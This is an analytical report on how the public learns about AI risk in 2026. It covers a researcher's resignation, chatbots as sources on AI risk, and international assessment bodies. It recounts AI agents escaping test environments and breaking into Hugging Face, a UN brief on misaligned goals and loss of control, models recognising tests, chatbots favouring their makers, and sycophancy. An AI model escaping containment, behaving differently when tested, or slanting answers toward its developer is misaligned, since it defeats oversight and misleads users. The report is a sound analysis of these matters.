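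The public's reaction then has its own effects. Kasperson and colleagues describe how Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. An escaped OpenAI agent could likewise damage trust in companies that had nothing to do with it. People can also play down a danger, as they did with smoking and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses.

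Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts, so "amplification" in their framework doesn't imply exaggeration. They argued that public reactions can correct technical assessments that leave out real harms, such as lost trust. That argument is persuasive for an accident like Three Mile Island, but less so for the probability of human extinction, which doesn't increase because more people are talking about it. Kasperson and colleagues also presented their framework as a starting point and left open whether it would ever predict public reactions.

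An event can alarm people because of what it suggests about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its *signal value*. A train crash may kill many people without causing much wider concern, because trains are well understood, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system can suggest that worse ones are coming. Kasperson and colleagues list two examples that resemble the events of 2026. People may infer from a waste leak at a hazardous site that its managers are not in control, or from an official's resignation on grounds of conscience that the managers are hiding something.

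### From the Hugging Face break-in to September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, resigned in September from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. His warning followed a summer of news about AI agents.

- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The same newsletter describes nationwide protests against data centres that month.
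- July: More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls it in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.
- Summer: OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that both companies paused some tests.
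- 26 August: Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, covered the company's official report. The next day, the headline of a news report by Muncaster (2026) quoted OpenAI calling the incident a "warning shot".
- 8 September: Coxon announced his resignation on the social platform X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people.
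- 9 September: Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes his personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade.
- 10 September: Lichtenberg reported that views of Coxon's post had passed 100 million and that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell".

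Journalists made small changes to some claims as they retold the story. Huamani wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people, but the figure counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Hubinger had written that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Stanciuc quoted him accurately but paraphrased him as saying that the company was "not on a path to finding one", which is a stronger claim.

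Coxon's argument was also more specific than most headlines. Stanciuc explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and that he said private companies should not be making such decisions alone. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry, described the event with more restraint, classing it as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because no harm had occurred.

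### What the dates cannot show

The July break-in may have influenced Coxon's decision to speak out, but the dates can't establish that. They also can't establish that the agents' escape or what Coxon said frightened the public.

They can't show that his post changed people's beliefs either. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* announced on 15 September that the resignation "propels AI risk into the public eye". The resignation plausibly drew attention to AI risk, but people can pay attention to a warning without accepting it. Quinnipiac's September poll found almost no change since March in what Americans expected AI to do to their daily lives.

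It is also unclear why this warning spread so much further than earlier ones. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that growing anger about data centres had made people more receptive to Coxon. Opposition to data centres became a majority view around the time of Sharma's post and kept growing, which fits this explanation. However, the Annenberg surveys found that although opposition to local data centres rose between spring and summer, people did not become gloomier about AI in general.

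Lichtenberg's other explanation is an *availability cascade*, a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People hear a claim repeatedly, find it more plausible as a result, and repeat it themselves. A post can set this off by chance, for example if a few popular accounts share it early. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence that Coxon is right.

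Other things had changed by September. AI agents had just hacked real companies, and a senior colleague and two other safety researchers publicly agreed with Coxon while still working at Anthropic. Because this is a single case, nobody can say how widely his post would have spread without these events.

### How AI risk could become partisan

Most voters will never read an AI bill, but many trust a politician or news outlet. A *partisan cue* is a signal from such a source about what people on one side think. If one party's leaders warned about extinction and the other's mocked the warnings, the two parties' supporters could come to disagree about the risk without learning anything new about AI. Kasperson and colleagues expect this kind of division when a risk becomes central to a political campaign, as partisans use stronger language and their supporters then interpret new evidence to fit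 the side they have taken.

Allaham and colleagues list three conditions for an issue to become politicised. The media must cover it heavily, the public must find it relevant, and political positions on it must diverge. By September 2026, AI was getting heavy coverage and a majority of Americans were worried about it, though few ranked it among their top issues.

Politicians had not divided strictly by party. While Cruz was calling the risk scary, Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, was working on legislation to pause AI development. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, moved over the summer to pause or restrict data centres. But Donald Trump had rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and his administration wanted to beat China in developing it. Some Republicans may therefore hear a call to slow down as criticism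 of Trump.

Party cues could explain why liberals have become more worried about human extinction since 2023, but so could different news habits. The undecided voters McCombs and Shaw interviewed in 1968 seemed to follow the news as a whole. In 18 of 24 comparisons, their priorities matched all the campaign news better than the news about their preferred candidate's party. Americans who now read only outlets that share their politics may form quite different ideas of what "AI risk" means.

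### Who pays to influence opinion

AI companies can influence opinion without advertising because they hold much of the evidence about their own systems, and journalists report it when the companies publish it. Reporters took many of their facts about the Hugging Face break-in, along with the phrase "warning shot", from OpenAI's account.

Some people in the industry also fund politics directly. A *super PAC* is an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reports that Silicon Valley executives and investors are putting more than $100 million into such an effort. "Big Tech" in the headline is a little imprecise, since money from executives and investors is not the same as money from companies.

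The Center for AI Safety campaigns for action on catastrophic risk, so it is not a neutral observer. It has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network.

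Safety groups also work with journalists. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), the safety research organisation FAR.AI announced a journalist workshop with the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Such training can make reporting more accurate, but it also lets the hosts influence which dangers reporters take seriously.

Total spending on each side is hard to compare. Super PACs must disclose their donors to election regulators, but those filings don't cover a company's publicity budget or a foundation's grant for training journalists.

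### Do companies exaggerate the danger?

Some critics think that AI companies talk about catastrophe to advertise their products' power. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI want to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours established firms. The motive is plausible, since both companies were preparing to go public when Coxon resigned, and a machine that could kill everyone would have to be extremely capable. Even Coxon's warning came close to a sales pitch when he predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything".

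Coxon doesn't fit the theory well. He later told Axios that he had left before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, but the company presents itself as the responsible one, and admitting that it had no plan for controlling superintelligence was an unlikely way to promote it.

Axios replies to the critics that dozens of people inside AI companies have sounded increasingly frightened, and that these insiders see models the public has not seen. This is decent evidence that the insiders are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right, because colleagues who talk mostly to each other can share the same mistake.

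Fortune notes that both companies must disclose risks to investors before they can sell shares to the public. SiliconANGLE quotes the investor Azeem Azhar, who said these disclosures would be the best test of whether Anthropic believes its own warnings. A company that left out the risk of human extinction would look insincere, but including it would prove little, since lawyers have good reason to list even remote risks in case investors sue.

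Defenders of the companies also point out that frightening the public invites regulation, which businesses usually try to avoid. Critics answer that a large company can afford rules that would ruin a small competitor. Looking at the particular rule a company wants helps in judging between these arguments. An expensive licence might protect Anthropic from new rivals, whereas a limit on the pace of development would restrict Anthropic too. The July letter, whose signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for tools to control the pace. Controlling the pace could still benefit companies that are already ahead, if it stopped others from catching up.

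The super PAC is evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole profits from fear. Donors who thought public alarm was good for business would have little reason to spend $100 million on a pro-AI campaign. Individual companies may still see an advantage in public alarm.

Claims about what AI can do are easier to check than claims about extinction. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in itself, so the evidence of OpenAI's hacking ability doesn't come only from OpenAI. Neither Hubinger nor anyone outside Anthropic can check his 10% figure in the same way. A financial motive would give readers reason to rely less on his word, but they still wouldn't know whether the figure was too high.

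## Chatbots as a source of information about AI risk

Someone who can't decide whether to believe Coxon or his critics can ask a chatbot. The answer will be quick and fluent, but the chatbot's maker has a stake in what people think of AI.

### How many people ask

Worldwide, 10% of people now use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is highest in the youngest age group (17%) and lowest in the oldest (5%). The figures come from the institute's annual Digital News Report, which draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette notes that chatbot use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States.

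These numbers probably understate how many people ask chatbots about AI risk, since a person who types "could AI wipe us out?" may not consider that looking for news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of AI to get information of any kind rose from 11% to 24% in a year.

Many users don't look beyond the chatbot's answer. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. A third of users also ask chatbots to judge how reliable a news source is.

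### Where an answer comes from

A model learns from text that includes years of argument about AI and published surveys of experts. Its developer then trains it to follow rules. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, quote several companies' rules. OpenAI's rules forbid steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should be "unbiased and even-handed" on political and social topics, but also "quite cautious" about actions that could harm Anthropic, including its reputation. Those two instructions are in tension when a user asks whether Anthropic is reckless.

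Web search matters even more for recent events. A model whose training ended in the spring of 2026 has no information about the Hugging Face break-in unless it searches the web. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that chatbots correctly answered 89–97% of questions about the day's news with search on and 51–61% with it off. The chatbots also relied on different sources. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude never did, probably in part because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site.

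A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools on false pro-China claims. The tools repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.

### Why so many models answer "10%"

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which appeared in November, is the most direct test of what models say about AI risk. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question was taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, so Kauk could compare the models' answers with the researchers'.

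| | 241 AI models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 10% | 5% |
| Mean estimate | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Range of the middle 90% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

When five chatbots each give an estimate of roughly 10%, their answers are closer to one opinion than to five independent ones, though a person who asked them might reasonably think the matter is settled. The models probably agree because they learned from much of the same text, including earlier experts' estimates, and because developers refine them in similar ways. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Their similar answers also don't show how much the researchers disagree.

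Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The estimate from a typical model rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. This could be because better models estimate the risk more accurately, but it could equally come from differences in training. When Kauk asked for the most likely cause of such a catastrophe, 88% of the answers were loss of control.

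The study used a single English prompt that required a numerical answer, with web search turned off, so an ordinary user might get a different answer. Asking for odds instead of a probability greatly changed the public's estimates, and it might change the chatbots' estimates too.

### Favouring the company that made it

Finke and Casper tested whether AI models discuss their own makers more favourably than other companies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 of those companies' models discuss them, using 25 kinds of request. Other AI models then scored how favourable each response was. Finke and Casper adjusted for the fact that some companies deserve worse coverage than others and some models are more favourable about every company. Their measure of favouritism is 0 if a company's models treat it like any other company, and would be 1 if they always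 gave the most favourable answers about their maker and the least favourable about every other company.

| Company | Favouritism towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
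| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

These are averages, and individual answers could be much more lopsided. In one extreme case, Grok read about an earlier version of itself consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering on Israel and Gaza. When asked what the user should do about xAI, Musk's company, it answered "No changes needed" and praised xAI's transparency.

No reader could detect a bias of 0.04 from a few conversations. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found another bias by changing a single detail in a question. An imaginary user who was considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini showed a slight bias against Google. Claude often mentioned a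 conflict of interest in its reasoning but rarely said that it had affected the estimate. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results may make it look worse than its competitors.

It isn't clear why the favouritism exists. A company could have trained it in deliberately, or it could be a side effect of training on text that employees wrote. Finke and Casper also raise a third possibility, that a model developed the tendency without any such influence. The experiments in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggest that the favouritism depends partly on which company a model is told made it. When researchers told models that they were a different company's product, the models came to prefer that company, even if it was fictional.

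Finke and Casper found favouritism in models from four companies, and at each company the newest models they tested showed the least. Developers may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

Neither study asked about catastrophic risk, and a chatbot that favours its maker wouldn't necessarily play down the danger. One that favours Anthropic might stress how well Anthropic handles risk, or how dangerous AI would be if less careful companies controlled it. Kauk asked about catastrophic risk but compared developers mainly by region, and found that models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than models from American ones. Few studies have directly tested how each company's chatbot describes AI risk.

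Some evidence suggests that language models are biased in favour of AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on careers, study, investments and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists of recommendations and usually came first. Giving a job an AI-related title raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%, although the real difference between matched jobs was under 3%. A model can apparently overstate the benefits of an AI career and also estimate a 10% chance that AI ends humanity.

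### How accurate chatbots are

The largest study of chatbots and news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

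*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025) reports significant problems in nearly half of the assistants' answers, but fewer answers were inaccurate than its headline suggests. Significant errors of accuracy affected 20% of answers, which is still a lot. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a missing link or a source that didn't support the claim, which affected 31%. The broadcasters behind the study had an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. The BBC's own ratings did show improvement, with significant problems falling from 51% of answers in an earlier round to 37%.

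Later tests produced conflicting results. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC stories. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, and GPT-5 got 85%. On a later day's questions, average accuracy was 87% with multiple-choice options and about 70% without them. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the firm Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) concluded that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions built around false stories from China, Iran and Russia.

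These figures don't show a trend, because a multiple-choice question about a place name is much easier than an open one about an election. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same year, the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. The end of refusals seems important because, although a chatbot that always answers is more convenient, its users lose a useful warning.

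None of these tests focused on AI risk, but the EBU and BBC's results by question give some indication of how chatbots might handle it. When asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 9% of answers had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 48% when asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Chatbots struggled most with fast-moving stories and with questions that mix fact and opinion, and AI risk involves both.

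### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Rewarding the answers people prefer can encourage it, since people often like being agreed with. A toolkit the EBU and BBC published with their study lists sycophancy among the errors developers should fix.

Chatbots also do worse when a question contains a mistake. For example, someone might misremember the news and ask why Google's agent broke into Hugging Face. A good answer would point out that the agent was OpenAI's. When Suzgun and colleagues added subtle errors like this to their questions, chatbots that had scored 88–96% on the sound questions scored between 19% and 70%. The worst chatbot accepted the invented fact 64% of the time.

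Sycophancy is harder to spot on a disputed question because the answer may contain no obvious factual error. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she lies awake worrying about extinction and asks whether her fear is justified. Her brother asks the same chatbot whether "all this doom stuff" is just marketing. The chatbot could give her Hubinger's estimate and give him the critics' case against the companies. Even if every sentence were accurate, both siblings would become more certain of their views and disagree more than before.

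### How well chatbots persuade

A chatbot can also change people's minds, at least when someone instructs it to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues. How developers trained and instructed the models mattered more than tailoring messages to each individual, which is how many people fear AI will persuade. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%.

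These methods worked by getting the models to include more information in their arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. So a chatbot's answer about AI risk that is full of statistics may be convincing partly because some of them are wrong.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human experts, including elite debaters, four of them world champions. The dialogue was in writing, so the debaters couldn't use their voices or presence.

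The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A 2025 experiment by some of the same researchers also reduced such beliefs. Whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert made no significant difference, which suggests that the evidence in the conversation mattered more than who presented it.

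These results don't apply directly to AI risk. Talking someone out of a false conspiracy theory leaves them better informed, but nobody can tell whether changing their estimate of extinction risk does too.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test of chatbots' answers about AI risk would have to treat facts and disputes differently. Researchers could mark answers to factual questions, such as who disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, as correct or incorrect. For disputed questions, such as the probability of extinction, they could check whether the answer conveys how widely experts disagree. An answer of only "about 10%" would score poorly, even though most models give that figure.

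Researchers could test for favouritism by asking every chatbot whether Anthropic is doing enough to keep its models under control, then repeating the question for OpenAI, Google and other developers. Criticism of a company from all the chatbots may be deserved, but if only the company's own chatbot defends it, favouritism is the more likely explanation. Researchers could also test for sycophancy by asking first as a worried user and then as a scornful one, and comparing the answers.

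Each question would need several attempts, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Kauk measured how consistently the models' estimates differed from one another and found a score of 0.54 for a single attempt and 0.85 for the average of five, where 1 is perfect consistency. The test should also use the apps that the public uses, with web search on. The questions should look like ordinary conversation, because a model might otherwise recognise the test and answer more even-handedly than it would for a customer.

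## Who assembles the evidence and how independent they are

Much of what journalists, ministers and chatbots tell the public about AI risk comes from a fairly small number of organisations. Two international assessments gather and weigh the research, and a few smaller groups supply many of the numbers. They all need money, experts and information, which come largely from governments, wealthy donors and AI companies.

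### How the IPCC makes an assessment

A *scientific assessment* is a report in which appointed experts review existing research and state what is known, disputed and unknown. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are 195 governments. Its reports go through five steps.

1. Governments decide whether to produce a report and when to publish it, according to De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*. They also agree on an outline of the chapters.
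2. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists. The IPCC's elected leaders choose the authors, who work without pay.
3. The authors write a first draft, and any interested expert can comment on it. For the Fifth Assessment Report, reviewers simply declared their own expertise, as the IPCC (2024) explains.
4. The authors write a second draft and a short Summary for Policymakers, which experts and governments review at the same time. Review editors check that the authors have considered every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025).
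5. Government delegates approve the summary line by line in a meeting with the authors. They accept the much longer chapters as a whole, without negotiating the wording.

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report took six years. It had more than 830 authors and editors, and about 2,000 reviewers who sent over 140,000 comments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*.

AI moves too fast for that timetable. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a range of estimates for how quickly the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles, with seven months at the slower end. At that rate, the length would double about ten times in six years, making it roughly a thousand times as long. If that trend held, an IPCC-style assessment could begin when AI could complete one-minute tasks and end when it could complete tasks that take two working days.

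The approval meeting is also a negotiation. Delegates have five days, with a sixth in reserve, to agree on every word of about 40 pages. An IPCC author writing in ECO Magazine calls the process "gruelling" and says they had to offer wording that still matched the underlying research. This makes it hard for governments to insert false claims, though they can still leave out true ones. In 2014, delegates deleted graphs of emissions by country income group from one summary. The graphs stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

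The IPCC gains commitment from governments through this bargaining, because a government that has agreed to every line of a summary will find it harder to dismiss the science later.

Even thousands of reviewers can miss a mistake. The IPCC's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too early. In 2010 the IPCC admitted the error, and its chair and the UN Secretary-General asked the world's science academies to review its procedures. By 2012 the IPCC had finished adopting reforms, including a policy on *conflicts of interest*, meaning financial, professional or other stakes that could bias what a source says. Its rules also include a protocol for dealing with possible errors.

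### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* began at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared body of evidence on advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours.

Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including a writing team of more than 30. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of an advisory panel. Canada nominated its chief science adviser and Brazil a university professor, according to the UK government. The panel commented on drafts, but governments didn't approve the text.

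Bengio, the chair, has the power that governments have at the IPCC. Under the project's original rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he chooses the writers and makes the final decision on scope and wording. This makes it possible to publish about once a year, but it also makes the report depend heavily on one person's judgement.

The same rules require the authors to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. An adviser who still objects to a near-final draft can have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix.

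Britain has more influence over the project than any other country. It owns the copyright, and the UK government (2025) has promised to provide the secretariat until there is "a suitable long-term international home". The secretariat's staff come from the UK AI Security Institute and from Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The British institute also tests AI models and, under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, released software for testing them, so it helps produce a report that reviews work like its own. Bengio and colleagues say that the writers had full discretion over the content. Readers could check that claim if the secretariat published every review comment with the authors' reply, as the IPCC does.

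The 2026 report's list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

### The UN panel and its two publications

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and limited it to non-military uses of AI. More than 2,600 people applied for its 40 places. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) bars UN employees from the panel, allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest.

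The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed them to the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the UN's account of the meeting. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian member had close links to Russian state institutions, including a bank. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to agree on rules for handling differences of opinion and to publish them.

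The UN's AI panel had to write those rules itself. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. The IPCC, by comparison, adopted its *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* in 1999 and had amended them at seven sessions by the 2013 version.

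The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and published its preliminary report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel calls the result a "broad consensus" and says it doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. That is a reasonable way for 40 people to finish a report in three months, but the panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, and readers can't tell how many members doubted a particular finding, or why.

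In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel concluded that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a goal that conflicted with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control, and said that stopping these agents didn't show that people could control more capable ones.

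The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), was more dramatic. It said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a sweeping conclusion to draw from one incident, even a serious one.

The panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on what it called an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had engaged METR. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's review was meant to be brief and to cover specific questions, and that METR said it was not a full investigation of the causes. Hugging Face could describe the attack on its own systems, but most evidence about what happened inside OpenAI came from OpenAI or with its permission.

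### Yoshua Bengio's two roles

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report.

The UN brief adds little independent support to the Safety Report's concerns about loss of control. Its three conditions closely match those in the Safety Report, published seven months earlier, and Bengio has campaigned publicly about existential risk. Both reports could be right about the conditions, but newspaper readers who learn that two international bodies are worried may reasonably take this as two separate confirmations.

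The overlap has some advantages. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the Safety Report's scope partly to complement the UN panel's work, which is easier to arrange when the same person helps to lead both. The panel's members elected Bengio themselves, and the other 39 can disagree with him. The Safety Report also draws on people who don't share his fears, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent sceptics of predictions that AI will soon become uncontrollable.

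Bengio's position on the Safety Report matters more because he has the final say over its wording. Appointing a different chair for the next edition would make any future agreement between the two bodies more informative, without implying that he had done anything wrong.

### The evidence dilemma

Both assessments describe an *evidence dilemma*. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but clear evidence may come too late to prevent the harm.

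Before July 2026, a government could have required companies to test hacking agents on computers with no route to the internet. It could have cited laboratory results and expert arguments, but not the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in made the case for such a rule much stronger, but a rule adopted afterwards could not prevent it. Waiting was tolerable in this case because the disclosed damage was limited, but it wouldn't be if the first clear evidence were a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

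Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early can also entrench measures that don't work. They report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. So a rule that covered only models initially trained with a great deal of computing power could miss some dangerous systems and burden companies whose models were harmless.

Someone could use the dilemma to justify a precaution against almost any imagined danger, so it matters how much the precaution costs and how easily a government could reverse it. Requiring companies to report incidents is fairly cheap, and a legislature can repeal the requirement. The reports would also provide some of the missing evidence.

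Better testing will not remove the dilemma entirely. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A good result may therefore mean that a model is safe, or only that it recognised the test.

### Where the numbers come from

The people who write assessments mostly review other people's research. A few organisations produce or collect much of the data, and they depend on AI companies to very different degrees.

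Our World in Data, which published Roser's comparison of opinion polls, belongs to a British charity and works with researchers at the University of Oxford. Grants and readers' donations pay for it. It mainly makes clear charts from other people's data, so it needs no special access to companies, but any error in the original data ends up in the charts.

Many of its AI charts use data from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power and money go into training models. When companies keep these figures secret, as they often do, Epoch AI infers them from public clues. Much of its funding has come from philanthropy, including grants from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI, whose models Epoch AI tests, also paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score.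 Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch AI later said it should have been more open.

Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly collection of figures on AI research, investment, test results, laws and public opinion. Past editions list Google and OpenAI as supporters, and the steering committee has included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Most of the figures come from published sources, but companies choose which test results to publish about their own models.

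The MIT AI Risk Repository is the catalogue of earlier risk lists that Allaham and colleagues used to sort news stories. Its compilers work from published documents and need no access to companies. The repository shows which risks researchers have written about but doesn't measure how likely they are, so a risk that appears in 40 lists isn't necessarily more likely than one that appears in four.

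Incident databases record harms that have already occurred. Editors at the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collect reports of these harms. The OECD, funded by its member governments, uses software to find incidents in the news. A database's count may rise because AI is causing more harm or because journalists are writing about it more. Neither database can include failures that companies keep to themselves. The UN panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

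Taxpayers fund government institutes that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, so these institutes don't depend on donors or customers. But they have largely relied on companies' voluntary cooperation to test models before release, and they answer to governments that may want their AI industry to grow.

METR measures what AI agents can do, including the length of the tasks they can complete. It is funded by donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of models and computing credits. Of these groups, it probably depends most on companies' cooperation, because some of its work requires access that the public doesn't have.

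METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, shows that access to a company's internal data can reveal things outsiders could hardly establish from published results. Using Anthropic's data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

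But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could give the same one. Readers have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence showed. One reason to trust METR is that it has criticised Anthropic, for example by saying that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. Still, a company can refuse access next time, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful.

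### Five questions about independence

"Independent" can mean free of governments, companies or donors, and few organisations are free of all three. Five questions can help readers check a claim of independence.

| Question | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Mostly governments; authors are volunteers | Britain provides the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
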